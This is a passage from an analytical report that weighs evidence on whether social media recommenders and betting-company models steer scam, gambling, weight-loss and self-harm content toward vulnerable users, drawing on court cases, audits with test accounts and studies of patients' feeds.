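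That statement is evidence for the attribution claim. Suppose a scammer sets an ad to be shown to any adult, and a woman clicks on it. If she then sees six scam ads a week instead of two, the ranking system has responded to her click, without the scammers singling her out. A system that ignored clicks would have kept showing her two. Some scammers may also use Meta's tools to target people who visited their sites, which would account for part of the increase. Reuters does not report how much users' exposure to scam ads increases after a click.

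The loop, in which people who click on scam ads get more of them, does not establish that the system discovers vulnerable users, because it selects people by their clicks. A lonely man who believed the offer and a journalist who was curious about it would both get more scam ads after clicking. It would be discovery if the lonely man got more of them before he had clicked on any, or if his exposure rose faster than the journalist's after the same click. A model that learns from similar users could well do this, since some people who resemble past clickers have never seen a scam ad. But the statement in the documents covers only people who have clicked.

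It is easier to show that scams on these platforms harm people than that recommenders discover vulnerable users. In a May 2025 presentation, Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. People lose money through these platforms, but the estimate includes scams that used no paid ads and does not show that repeat clickers lose the most. Showing more scam ads to people who click on them is a serious problem even without such discovery, because falling for one scam is clearer evidence than any embedding that a person may fall for another.

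Meta also changed the auction in a way that could affect who sees the remaining scam ads. Under a policy it called "penalty bids", it began charging suspected scammers more when it was not certain enough to ban them. Stone said tests showed that scam reports declined afterwards and that ad revenue fell slightly.

Fewer scam ads need not mean better protection for the most susceptible people. Suppose a fake investment site replaces the casino in the earlier auction and bids $20 per sign-up against the $0.05 shoe ad. Without a penalty, it wins for anyone whose predicted chance of signing up is above 0.25%, as the casino did. If the penalty halves the value of the bid, the threshold rises to 0.5%. People with a 0.3% chance no longer see the ad, but someone with a 1% chance still does, because the bid for that person is worth $0.10 after the penalty. Fewer people see the ad, but those who still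 do are on average more likely to respond to it. Whether this happened at Meta would depend on the size of the penalties and on who still saw the ads.

### Weight-loss ads after an eating disorder

The most direct evidence on weight-loss ads is an interview study cited by Ali and colleagues, *The Distressing Ads That Persist* (Gak, Olojo and Salehi, 2022). Its participants, who had histories of disordered eating, dieting or body stigma, kept receiving weight-loss ads and said the ads harmed them emotionally and physically.

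In these interviews, researchers asked people with a relevant vulnerability how the ads affected them, which was not possible with the Facebook panel. But the interviews cannot show that people who have had an eating disorder see more weight-loss ads than other people do. Such ads are common, and someone in recovery may notice and remember the ones that others scroll past.

It is also unclear why the ads persisted. A woman who searched for diets every day while she was ill may since have recovered, but the platform may simply be choosing ads based on her old searches and clicks. She could also be on a weight-loss company's customer list, in which case the company chose her. Interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations because participants see the ads but not how they were targeted.

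The interviews reveal a kind of harm that the ranking formula misses. Gambling ads usually harm people who respond to them, but a weight-loss ad can upset someone who never clicks on it. The data may then contain no sign of the harm, or only a pause that the system counts as interest.

### A betting company's model of its own customers

Gambling ads can reach a problem gambler because a betting company has studied its own customers, because gambling sites have sent a platform data about their visitors, or because the platform has picked that person out of a broad audience. These routes involve different data and different people making the choices, though news coverage often treats them as the same.

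A lawsuit in England produced unusually detailed evidence about the records of Sky Betting and Gaming, an online betting company. The claimant, known in court as RTM, was a problem gambler who bet with the company and lost large sums. He sued over its use of cookies, its processing of his data and its marketing between 2017 and 2019, arguing that they had made him gamble and lose more. The High Court ruled in his favour in January 2025.

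Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports that the company kept around 500 continuously updated data points on each customer. Its marketing staff used them to build "propensity models", which predict what a customer is likely to do next. According to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*, one model estimated whether customers who bet on sports before matches would also bet during them. Others predicted which bingo players would try side games, or flagged "abnormally high activity customers" so that the company could improve its offers to them.

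The customers' responses to these offers then went back into the data. The judge called this "something of a continuous feedback loop". It closely resembles the retraining loop on social media platforms.

The company also had a system for suppressing marketing to customers at risk. Computer Weekly reports that the company's models identified RTM as a "high-value" customer, while its risk checks never rated his risk high enough to stop the marketing. The company had set the financial triggers so high that RTM, who had modest means, could not have reached them even by spending all the money he could get. The company's own witnesses accepted that some of the most attractive "high-value" customers might also be those most at risk.

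This case is the clearest real example in the gambling evidence of how emergent targeting can work. The company's stated goal was to target valuable customers, and its models directed offers at a man who was valuable to it because he had a gambling problem. The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers when it investigated a later period, in 2023. Both findings can be true, because a model used to identify heavy spenders can also pick out people with a gambling addiction, even if nobody intends it to.

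But the system belonged to a betting company that had RTM's betting records, so it did not have to infer from his reading habits or sleepless nights that he might gamble too much. The case is therefore weak evidence that recommenders discover vulnerable users on their own. It also concerns only one man, so it cannot show how often the models ranked problem gamblers above heavy bettors who could afford it. The High Court left compensation for later, so it did not decide how much the marketing added to his losses.

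### How the appeal changed the case

The Court of Appeal set aside the High Court's ruling in April 2026 (*RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*, 2026). The High Court had found that RTM's consent to the cookies and marketing was not valid, partly because his gambling problem impaired his ability to choose freely. The Court of Appeal held that this was the wrong test. A company has to prove, objectively, that the customer clearly signalled agreement and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what was in the customer's mind, and his vulnerability does not matter for this purpose.

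The Court of Appeal also held that the judge was not entitled to find that the company had used cookies to send RTM personalized direct marketing, so that finding should not count as evidence. It held too that the judge was wrong to treat the company's profiling of RTM for marketing as necessarily unlawful. In its five successful grounds of appeal, the company did not dispute that its models had labelled RTM "high-value", so the appeal does not undermine that part of the account in the same way.

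The Court of Appeal ruled that the case must return to the High Court. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that the appeal judges' side remarks may have opened up a different line of argument, and IMGL's *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* points to their warnings about whether companies process vulnerable people's data fairly. On September 28, 2026, RTM received partial permission for a further appeal, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). One of the issues he raised is whether consent has a subjective element.

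Even when a company has valid consent to profile its customers, its model can send the most offers to the people those offers hurt most.

### Tracking data from gambling sites

A social media platform can get some of a betting company's records from the company's website, usually through a tracking pixel, a piece of code that a website owner adds to its pages. When a visitor loads a page, the code reports the visit to the platform. *PixelConfig* (Ghani, Vekaria and Shafiq, 2026) studied Meta's pixel on health websites and found that it can collect button clicks and page details, along with cookies that help identify the visitor.

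In February 2025, the Observer, a British newspaper, tested 150 gambling websites. CADE Project's *UK gambling websites breach data protection laws* reports that 52 of them automatically sent visitors' data to Meta before the visitors could consent, and that ads for gambling sites appeared soon after the visits. The sites included well-known brands such as Hollywoodbets and Sporting Index. According to Amusement Network's *UK Gambling Firms Secretly Shared User Data with Facebook*, Meta replied that its terms require websites to obtain consent.

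The investigation shows that Meta received data about gambling, which probably affected which ads people saw. It doesn't establish whether advertisers or Meta's models chose who saw them. A casino can ask Meta to advertise to people who have visited its website, in which case the casino does the targeting. Meta's models can also use the visit to help predict who will respond to other gambling ads. Someone who sees a casino ad an hour after visiting a casino's site can't tell which of these happened.

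The ads did not depend on anyone being a problem gambler either. They appeared after the newspaper's test visits, so a single visit may be enough. *Meta Requires More Transparency About Anti-Gambling Ads Than Gambling Ads*, by the British digital rights organization Open Rights Group, warns that the data could lead Meta to flood people who have gambling problems with gambling ads. The worry is reasonable because these people probably visit gambling sites more often and at more unusual hours, but the newspaper's test did not compare them with casual visitors.

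Platforms may also need outside tracking data to find gamblers. In the casino auction described earlier, the model needed data on which users had deposited money in the past. Deposits happen on the casino's website, so the platform learns about them only if the casino or someone else reports them. The casino never has to identify anyone as a problem gambler, but it supplies the examples used to train the model. If a small group of compulsive players makes a large share of the deposits, they will also make up a large share of those examples.

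In September 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office reprimanded Sky Betting and Gaming over its data sharing. Computer Weekly reports that the company had used advertising cookies to process people's data without consent for seven weeks in early 2023 and unlawfully shared customers' information with advertising companies.

### Whether a platform has found problem gamblers by itself

None of these studies, court cases or press investigations shows a platform finding problem gamblers on its own. Showing that would require comparing problem gamblers with other users who have the same record of gambling-related clicks and visits, using ads whose advertisers had selected neither group. The Facebook panel comes closest to ruling out targeting by advertisers, since it isolated ads with default targeting, but it included no data on anyone's gambling.

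The lack of proof that recommenders target vulnerable users with these ads is weak evidence that they don't, because few people outside the platforms could have seen it. Open Rights Group found that in the UK, Meta's public ad library gives much less information about gambling ads than about ads that warn against gambling. The library lists the age and gender of the people who saw the warnings, because Meta classes them as political, but it doesn't list these for ordinary casino ads.

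Advertisers can also use proxies to target a vulnerable group without naming it. In *Profiling by Proxy*, a report for Open Rights Group, Dent (2025) argues that restrictions on ad targeting can therefore never be fully effective. Open Rights Group notes that a gambling company cannot ask Meta for people with low incomes, but it can choose interests that suggest renting a home or looking for work. If poorer people saw more of a casino's ads, an outsider would have to rule out such a choice by the casino before attributing the difference to the platform.

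Publishing the age and gender of everyone who saw a casino ad would help researchers repeat the Facebook panel's analysis on far more gambling ads than the few hundred it had. But it would not show which viewers were problem gamblers, because a 40-year-old man who bets £5 on football each weekend would be counted in the same group as one who has just gambled away his rent.

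## Test accounts that imitate body anxiety and distress

A *test account* is an account that researchers run to imitate a user and observe the recommendations it gets. Unlike in a Facebook panel or a court case, the researchers control everything the platform learns about this user, so they know which signals the recommendations could be based on. But nobody behind the account has an eating disorder or feels distressed, and the account's behaviour is only a guess about how such a person would act.

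### How an audit works

A full audit has five steps:

1. Researchers open a new account on a clean phone and enter an age, often the youngest the platform allows.
2. They follow a script, such as pausing on and liking every video about dieting and skipping everything else.
3. They record what the feed recommends for a fixed time.
4. They sort the recorded videos with a coding scheme, a set of written definitions of what counts as, say, self-harm content.
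5. They run a comparison account that differs in one respect, such as its name or the videos it likes, and compare the two feeds.

Campaign groups have run most of the best-known audits, and they often leave out the fifth step. Without it, they can show that a platform recommended harmful videos to a child's account, but not how much the child's apparent anxiety influenced those recommendations.

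### Six boys worried about their looks

The newest audit is *The Looks Trap*, which the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, published in November 2026. It concerns "looksmaxxing", an online trend in which young men try to become as attractive as possible. The advice ranges from skincare and exercise to starvation diets, unregulated drugs and striking the bones of the face to reshape them.

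*TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos...* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which researchers created six TikTok accounts for imaginary 13-year-old boys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. The researchers scrolled through the "For You" feed for two hours, imitating body anxiety by pausing on videos and liking them, and analyzed 6,781 recommended posts. Harmful looksmaxxing posts appeared within eight minutes. In the second hour, seven in ten posts concerned body image or looksmaxxing, and the researchers judged that one in four broke TikTok's safety rules. Five of the six accounts received at least one post about suicide or self-harm, and three received a run of them towards the end.

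The Center for Countering Digital Harm's campaign page *Eight Minutes. That's All It Took* reports that test accounts received 19 times as many suicide and self-harm recommendations after researchers simulated worsening body anxiety. Pixel Magazine's *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (2026) explains that this ratio compares the second hour of the test with the first, not anxious boys with other boys.

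The number of suicide or self-harm posts in the first hour was probably small. The researchers calculated that one post broke the rules every 29 seconds in the second hour, which works out to about 745 posts across the six accounts. Even if all of them were about suicide or self-harm, a 19-fold rise would imply only about 39 in the first hour, or six or seven per account. The true number must be lower, since many of the violations concerned looksmaxxing. A large ratio is easier to reach from a small starting number, though the second hour is no less worrying for a 13-year-old who goes through it.

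*Опасный ролик каждые 29 секунд. Комплексы 13-летних оказались отличным товаром* (Antipov, 2026) reports that harmful looksmaxxing posts only tripled between the two hours. They may have started from a higher level, so the two ratios do not show which kind of post increased more in number.

### Amplifying a signal or discovering a condition

When a test account lingers on body-image videos and then gets more of them, the feed is amplifying a signal. This supports the attribution claim but not the discovery claim. The same is true of the extra scam ads that Meta shows to people who click on scam ads.

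Escalation to a topic the account never engaged with is better evidence. When an account likes only gym videos and its feed begins to fill with self-harm posts, the recommender has connected the two topics by itself, perhaps because many people who linger on one also linger on the other. If a comparison account that likes football videos just as often gets far fewer self-harm posts, the researchers can attribute the difference to the interest in the gym.

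Published descriptions of *The Looks Trap* differ on whether its accounts meet this condition. Faisal writes that the researchers paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building. If that is right, the 19-fold rise would be escalation to a new topic. But Pixel Magazine includes videos about suicide and self-harm among those the accounts paused on and liked. If Pixel Magazine is right, most of the rise could be ordinary amplification of a topic the accounts had already engaged with.

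The first self-harm post is less ambiguous, because an account cannot have liked such a post on TikTok before receiving one. One account received its first within five minutes. TikTok may have recommended the post because the account had shown an interest in appearance, or it might have recommended the post to any new account. The published descriptions mention no comparison account that could show which explanation is right.

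Reporting the fastest of several accounts also makes a platform look quicker to show self-harm posts than it usually is. If each account had a 10% chance of meeting such a post in its first five minutes, the chance that at least one of six would do so is 47%. The six accounts in this test viewed 6,781 posts in total over two hours each, or about six seconds per post. At that pace, an account would see nearly 50 posts in five minutes.

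The audit does not establish Pixel Magazine's conclusion that the system looks for psychological weak points and exploits them to keep the user watching. A healthy boy who enjoys lifting weights could pause on and like the same videos as a boy who hates his body, and the feed would have no basis for treating them differently. Researchers can use test accounts to learn what a pattern of behaviour leads to, but they need real people to find out whether vulnerable users show that pattern more often than others.

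### When only the username differed

*Deadly by Design* (2022), an earlier audit by the same group, then called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, did have comparison accounts. Researchers opened two TikTok accounts in each of four countries, all with a stated age of 13. One account in each pair, which the group called "standard", had a randomly generated female name. The other, which it called "vulnerable", had a username containing "loseweight", because earlier research on Instagram had found that people who promote eating disorders often choose such names.

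The researchers followed the same procedure for both kinds of account. When a video about body image, mental health, eating disorders, self-harm or suicide appeared, they watched it for ten seconds and liked it. They skipped all other videos immediately. They recorded the first 30 minutes of each feed and found 595 videos on these topics.

| Category | Four standard accounts | Four "loseweight" accounts | Ratio |
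|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98 | 249 | 2.5 |
| Body image | 87 | 17 | 0.2 |
| Eating disorders | 29 | 35 | 1.2 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 6 | 74 | 12.3 |

The last row is the source of a widely repeated claim that TikTok showed vulnerable teenagers 12 times as many self-harm videos. In the introduction, the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, writes that TikTok "identifies the user's vulnerability and capitalizes on it".

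In one respect this is the right test for discovery, because a username is not a record of engagement. If the username alone changed the feed, the system would have used it as a proxy for vulnerability. But the other rows fit this explanation poorly. The most obvious response to "loseweight" would be to recommend videos about losing weight, which the researchers coded as body image, yet the accounts with that name received 80% fewer body image videos. The eating disorder counts were nearly the same.

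TikTok's system might have learned that people with such usernames are often in distress, and moved directly to videos about distress. Chance could also have produced the pattern. If a few of the "loseweight" accounts happened to receive a sad video early on, the script required the researcher to like it, which would have brought more sad videos and more likes. This loop could have turned a small early difference into a large gap after half an hour. It was probably at work, since the share of mental health videos in these accounts' feeds rose from 6% in the first ten minutes to 27% in the last ten.

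Repeating the test on many accounts would separate the two explanations, but four pairs are too few. If the username had no effect, the "loseweight" account would still come out ahead in all four countries one time in 16. The videos within a feed are not independent, so the 74 self-harm videos provide much less evidence than 74 separate observations would. The published totals also combine the four accounts. If one of them had received 56 of the 74 videos, the other three would have averaged six each, which is 4 times the standard account's average of 1.5 instead of 12 times.

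The audit also lacked accounts that showed no interest in body image or mental health. All eight followed the anxious script, so comparing them tests the effect of the username but not of the anxious behaviour. A standard account received its first video about suicide after 2 minutes and 38 seconds, and the study cannot show whether an account that liked only pet videos would have received one later.

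### What counts as harmful

The coding scheme can change the results as much as the feed does. In *Deadly by Design*, the body image category included every video about weight loss, even those with healthy advice, and the self-harm category included a video of someone throwing away their blades to try to stop. The researchers defend these broad definitions by arguing that they often cannot tell what a video's maker intended, and that a recovery video can distress someone who is still ill. Both points are reasonable, but under these definitions a feed that moves a teenager from dieting tips to recovery videos would score as worse, although some clinicians might prefer it.

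The same problem affects the group's figure of 13.2 billion views for TikTok hashtags that host eating disorder videos. Of the 56 hashtags, 35 contained a high concentration of videos promoting eating disorders. These 35 had 59.9 million views, less than 0.5% of the total. The other 21, which mixed harmful videos with healthy discussion, had almost all the views.

A student project at Purdue University gives some idea of that mixture. Brouk reports in *Purdue Psychological Sciences undergraduate researcher examines how TikTok may amplify eating disorder* that Veronica Chavez Hamilton collected 2,647 videos from hashtags related to eating disorders in 2024 and 2025. She found many recovery videos, but much more of the language she associated with risk than language about recovery. A recommender that merely matched users with the topic would therefore show them a good deal of harmful material.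 The project used no test accounts, so it measures what people post under these hashtags, not what TikTok recommends. Hamilton does report that TikTok suggested searches such as "anna food tips" ("anna" is code for anorexia) and kept doing so for weeks after she had collected her data. She had been studying the subject intensively, so these suggestions too may be amplification.

*Pervasive-by-design* (2025), by the Molly Rose Foundation, coded harmful content the most broadly. The foundation is named after Molly Russell, a British girl who died by suicide at 14. A coroner found that harmful content on social media had played a "more than minimal" part in her death. The foundation's researchers used accounts that presented as a 15-year-old girl. They first spent several months examining posts under hashtags about suicide, self-harm and depression, which gave the platforms evidence that the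 accounts were interested in these topics. They then watched recommended videos and coded 96% of 342 on TikTok and 97% of 300 on Instagram as likely to be harmful.

These percentages include videos about intense hopelessness or misery that the researchers considered risky mainly when someone watches a lot of them. They counted each one because the feed supplied so many, even though a single sad video might do no damage. This is a sensible way to assess a depressed teenager's evening on TikTok, but it means the 96% cannot be compared with a count of videos that break the platform's rules.

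The foundation found that posts in TikTok's feed were three times as likely to promote suicide or self-harm as the most popular posts under the hashtags, and eight times as likely to refer to suicide methods. The accounts had already shown an interest in the subject, but the feed showed them more extreme posts than they would have found at the top of a hashtag. This is rough evidence of escalation, because the researchers collected the hashtag posts months before the feed posts, and TikTok's moderators may remove extreme posts sooner when they become popular.

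### Instagram's accounts for teenagers

A strict script gives researchers control but makes the imaginary user unrealistic. *Scary Feeds*, by the American advocacy group Accountable Tech, used a looser one. In September 2024, Meta began moving younger American users into Instagram Teen Accounts, which have stricter default settings. In spring 2025, Accountable Tech asked five people aged 18 to 22 to run such accounts for two weeks, for up to an hour a day. Each account had an invented name, an age between 14 and 17, and a fixed list of accounts to follow. Four followed popular influencers in fitness, dieting or health, and the fifth, the control, followed ten of the most popular accounts on Instagram. Otherwise, participants could like, save and comment on posts much as they would on their own accounts.

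They flagged 61 recommended posts as "harmful, disturbing, or obscene". Accountable Tech deliberately did not define these words, so one person's threshold may have been much lower than another's. The five accounts ran for at most 70 hours in total, which makes the rate a little under one flagged post an hour. *The Looks Trap* reported one violation every 29 seconds. The audits studied different platforms and counted different things, but the size of the gap shows how strongly such rates depend on method.

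Nearly all the posts glorifying thinness went to the account of an imaginary 15-year-old girl who followed fitness influencers but no dieting accounts. Her feed began with fitness, moved to dieting, and included posts promoting disordered eating by the sixth day. An imaginary 14-year-old who followed ten weight-loss influencers received a broad mixture of posts. The change in the 15-year-old's feed looks like escalation, but each test account had a different operator. Hers may have lingered on the thinness posts out of alarm, which the system could have recorded as interest.

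The control account illustrates the problem best. It received 28 of the 35 posts that participants considered sexually explicit. After its operator liked a couple of suggestive videos and pressed "Interested" on another, about 80% of the feed concerned relationships or crude sex jokes. Some participants also noticed that the recommendations had begun to match their own interests instead of those of the teenager they were playing. The control account's experience is better evidence that the feed responds quickly to a few taps than that such a feed is typical of Instagram, as Accountable Tech suggests it may be. The account therefore could not serve as a neutral baseline for the others.

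### The platforms' objections and the auditors' replies

TikTok rejected the findings of *The Looks Trap*. Antipov reports that the company argued that deliberately interacting with certain kinds of post does not reflect how teenagers normally behave, and that no conclusions could be drawn from the results about its young users as a whole. Faisal reports that TikTok also pointed to the small number of test accounts, its safety features for teenagers and the keyword filters available to parents.

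The objection is correct about the rates. Few teenagers like every video on a topic and skip all others within seconds, and skipping that quickly also shortens the time between harmful videos. If one video in four is harmful, someone who spends seven seconds on each will see a harmful one about every half minute, while someone who watches each for 30 seconds will see one every two minutes.

The Molly Rose Foundation's researchers do not claim to show what a typical child sees, and they did not try to copy teenagers' habits. They argue that the test is a fair check on the safeguards because the platforms did recommend these videos to an account with a child's age. This argument is persuasive. If a platform promises to keep certain material from 13-year-olds, a handful of accounts can prove that it sometimes fails to do so, even if the script they follow is not typical, just as a few test purchases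 can prove that a shop sells alcohol to children.

Meta defended Teen Accounts by citing a survey in which 94% of American parents said the accounts would be helpful. Accountable Tech replied that the survey had given parents a summary of the features and asked for their opinion, so it did not measure what teenagers see. The reply is right, although five test accounts cannot measure what millions of teenagers see either.

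Some campaigners also make claims about the effect on users. Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) says in its subtitle that TikTok's feed "encourages self-harm and suicidal ideation". Evidence of encouragement has to come from people, because a test account has no state of mind for a video to change. Test accounts cannot support the exploitation claim for the same reason. The researcher decides in advance that the account will watch for ten seconds, so the audit cannot show whether a vulnerable person would have watched longer than other people, or how they would have felt the next day.

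## What people with eating disorders or poor body image see in their feeds

To learn what people with eating disorders see, researchers need those people's own feeds, because test accounts aren't used by people who are ill. Several teams have therefore assessed participants through a diagnosis or questionnaire, then examined the posts they received. Some used data donation, in which users give researchers a record of what a platform showed them. These studies measure exposure directly, but they are less able to show what caused it, because people with an eating disorder may also search, follow and watch differently from other people.

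### A month of TikTok videos from 91 people

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, University of Melbourne, 2024) is the most detailed comparison. It analyzed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy controls. About three quarters of those with eating disorders had anorexia.

*Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team collected such records from what appear to be the same 42 patients, aged 16 to 38 and almost all women. Each participant asked TikTok for a copy of their data, which included a link to every video delivered to them. A program then looked up each video's hashtags, which the researchers used to sort the videos.

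The last of the 2024 study's four categories, "toxic" eating disorder videos, resembles older "pro-anorexia" material that presents anorexia as a way of life. The increases below come from the paper's abstract, as quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, a psychotherapist's article.

| Category | Increase in patients' feeds over controls' | Patients' level as a multiple of controls' |
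|---|---|---|
| Appearance | +146% | 2.5 |
| Dieting | +335% | 4.4 |
| Exercise | +142% | 2.4 |
| Toxic eating disorder videos | +4,343% | 44 |

The last figure is so large partly because healthy people almost never receive these videos. In the 2026 paper, patients received an average of 5,871 videos in the month, 39 of which promoted eating disorders. If that was 44 times as many as controls received, controls would have averaged about one a month. This estimate is rough because the two papers identified hashtags differently.

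Patients also varied widely around the average. Half received fewer than 14 such videos and some received none, but for one patient they made up a fifth of the feed. Hashtags are also an imperfect guide to content. About a quarter of the videos identified in the 2026 paper had both recovery hashtags and hashtags that promote eating disorders, so the 2024 study may have counted some attempts at support as toxic.

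### Whether likes explain the gap

Patients were much more likely than controls to receive dieting videos, but only slightly more likely to engage actively with them. In *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review of the research, Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) describe the difference in what the two groups received as independent of likes, and suggest that TikTok was responding to passive signals such as watch time. Scott Griffiths, who led all three papers, discloses that he has done paid work for TikTok and unpaid work for Meta.

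Likes could still affect what TikTok recommends even if patients like dieting videos only slightly more often than healthy users do. Suppose a patient receives 400 dieting videos and likes 6% of them, while a healthy user receives 100 and likes 5%. The patient has liked 24 videos and the healthy user only five. A stricter test would compare what patients and healthy users received after liking the same number of dieting videos.

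Watch time could produce a large gap even if likes had no effect. Suppose that once a day TikTok multiplies the share of dieting videos in a user's feed by the ratio of the time she spends on each one to the time she spends on each other video. If she watches dieting videos 10% longer than others, their share will be 4.2 times its original level after 15 days, which is close to the gap in the Melbourne study. If she watches them no longer than others, their share will stay the same. TikTok's real system is far more complicated, but it would not need to detect an illness to produce a fourfold difference.

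The records covered one month, and patients could have revealed their interests to TikTok through months of earlier viewing. The gap that remains after accounting for likes is therefore not evidence of discovery, and the psychotherapist's article goes too far when it reports that patients were more likely to receive these videos before indicating their preferences.

Patients in the study found it substantially harder than controls to stop using TikTok, yet their records showed no statistically significant difference in how much they used it. This counts against the idea that the illness kept them on the app longer overall. But individual patients' monthly totals ranged from 62 to 16,911 videos, so a study of this size could miss a considerable difference. The illness might also have made them watch dieting videos for longer and other videos for less time.

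### Meta's study of 1,149 teenagers

Meta's researchers found a similar pattern on Instagram in an internal study that Reuters disclosed in October 2025. According to the full Reuters story, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, the researchers asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year how often, if ever, they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. They then manually reviewed a sample of the posts each teenager had seen over three months.

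Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies, "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. The category included posts that prominently displayed the chest, buttocks or thighs, posts that explicitly judged body types, and posts about disordered eating or negative body image. Instagram did not ban such posts, although Meta's advisers had supported limiting them.

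The unhappier group also saw more posts on subjects other than bodies, which Meta classed under headings such as "Risky behavior", "Harm & Cruelty" and "Suffering". In total, sensitive material made up 27% of what that group saw, compared with 13.6% for the others. A system that had picked up only on insecurity about appearance would not obviously produce this wider gap. General distress, differences in age or a taste for provocative posts might explain it better.

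Meta's researchers wrote that it was "not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings" and that unhappy teenagers might be seeking out the material. The survey question makes the direction harder to establish because it was about how people felt *after using Instagram*, so it may have selected teenagers partly by what Instagram had shown them. A girl who is insecure about her body but sees only football and baking has less reason to say that Instagram makes her feel worse. A body image questionnaire that did not mention Instagram would have better separated poor body image from exposure to the material.

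Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and improving its products. He said Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers on Instagram since July 2025. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrics professor who reviewed the research for Reuters, called its methods robust and said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. Her second judgment is harder to defend, because the study measured what teenagers saw, not what Instagram's system had inferred about them.

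Meta's existing screening tools could not detect 98.5% of the sensitive posts because engineers had built them to find posts that break the rules. The ranking system can learn who lingers on these posts without such tools, so a platform may show some users more of a kind of material than others before it can measure that material.

These two studies give the exposure claim good support. Both found that the more vulnerable group saw several times as much of the relevant material, even though they studied different platforms, only one was done inside the company, and one used diagnoses while the other used a survey. Neither sample represents all users, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

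### Engagement and recommendations among students

In *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content*, Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel (2024) surveyed 230 undergraduates, most of them women, to look for links between what people engage with, what TikTok recommends to them and how ill they are. Dolan's *Can TikTok exacerbate eating disorders?* (2024) reports that the students looked up their last 20 recommended videos and noted which concerned appearance or eating and which they had liked, shared or commented on.

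Students who engaged more with such videos were recommended more of them. They also compared themselves more often with people they considered better-looking, and students who did this had more symptoms. Total screen time was unrelated to symptoms, which fits the Melbourne finding that patients and controls used TikTok equally.

The first link may partly reflect how the students recorded their activity. They could engage only with videos they had received, so a student with two appearance videos among her 20 could like at most two, while one with 15 could like 15. Even if TikTok ignored likes, students who received more appearance videos would tend to like more of them. Dondzilo and colleagues also did not measure watch time. Because they surveyed each student only once, their results are compatible with amplification but cannot show that engagement came first.

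### What people say about their own feeds

Interviews, unlike viewing records, can reveal why people watch videos they do not want. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, analyzed interviews with 17 young women in the UK who had experience of an eating disorder or disordered eating. The women brought up algorithms without being asked specifically about them. They described watching one unhelpful video and then receiving many more. Some felt a strong impulse to keep watching even when they knew a video was bad for them.

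This account fits the watch-time explanation well, because TikTok may count time spent watching in dismay as interest. But Parnell and colleagues chose these 17 interviewees from a group of 30 because the 17 had discussed TikTok's effects on their mental health. The interviews therefore show how the loop can feel, but not how common it is.

Results from a larger set of interviews were more mixed. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes a 2026 paper led by Paula Saukko, based on interviews with 31 British adults who had current or past eating disorders. They described seeing weight-loss and beauty videos repeatedly on TikTok and Instagram, and some felt "bombarded" with diet and fitness ads, as participants in earlier research on weight-loss ads had. Many also used the same platforms to find recovery advice, body-positive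 posts and messages about self-compassion. They blocked upsetting accounts, reported ads and saved supportive posts for difficult moments.

The interviews may describe older versions of these feeds, because Saukko's 2022 conference paper, *Mental Health and the Libertarian Structures of Social Media Platforms*, also reports on 31 interviews with people with eating disorders, probably the same ones. As Deccan Herald points out, participants' reports that the platforms steered them towards diet content are personal experiences, not causal findings. Still, they show that a feed can give someone both support and harmful material in the same evening, so counting only the harmful posts would miss part of its effect.

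### When recovery videos bring harmful ones

Even posts that support recovery may be harmful. For *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues collected the top 25 TikTok posts under each of ten recovery hashtags, using a browser that was not logged in. Half of the 250 posts contained something that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as calorie counts, comparisons of weight before and after recovery, or a romantic portrayal of starvation. Many of the same posts also encouraged recovery.

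The 42 patients received an average of 139 recovery videos in the month, more than three times the number of videos that promoted eating disorders. But patients who received more of one kind also tended to receive more of the other. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the patients came in exactly the same order on both counts. It was still 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for the total number of videos, so heavy use of TikTok does not explain it. The researchers also put videos with both kinds of hashtag in a separate category, so double counting does not explain it either.

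TikTok's system may treat the two kinds of video as one subject, since the same people tend to watch both. If so, a woman who looks for help could receive harmful videos she never wanted. Some patients may instead seek out both kinds themselves. Knowing which kind appeared first in each feed would help to distinguish these explanations, but Griffiths and colleagues did not examine this. They cite an earlier study of Pinterest in which viewing recovery posts led to recommendations for posts that reinforced eating disorders.

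Patients who received more videos of either kind did not have significantly worse or milder symptoms. With 42 people, the study could reliably detect only fairly strong correlations, of about 0.41 or more. The 2024 comparison found more severe symptoms in people whose feeds contained more harmful material. That result may reflect the large differences between patients and healthy controls, whereas the later study compared patients only with each other.

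### Four ways to explain the same gap

A feed full of diet videos might cause an eating disorder, but someone who already has one might fill her feed with those videos, which would be *reverse causation*. Friends and ranking systems could also contribute. Each explanation predicts a different order of events or a different source for the extra videos.

| Main cause of the gap | Observation that would support it over the others |
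|---|---|
| People seek the material | Searches and new follows come before the increase, and people with the same searches and follows see equal amounts |
| Friends share it | The extra videos arrive in messages or from friends' accounts, and the ranked recommendations show no gap |
| The system amplifies a small interest | Slightly longer viewing comes before the increase, and the gap shrinks in a randomly assigned group whose feed ignores watch time |
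| The material worsens the condition | Symptoms increase after exposure does, and ease in people randomly assigned to see less of it |

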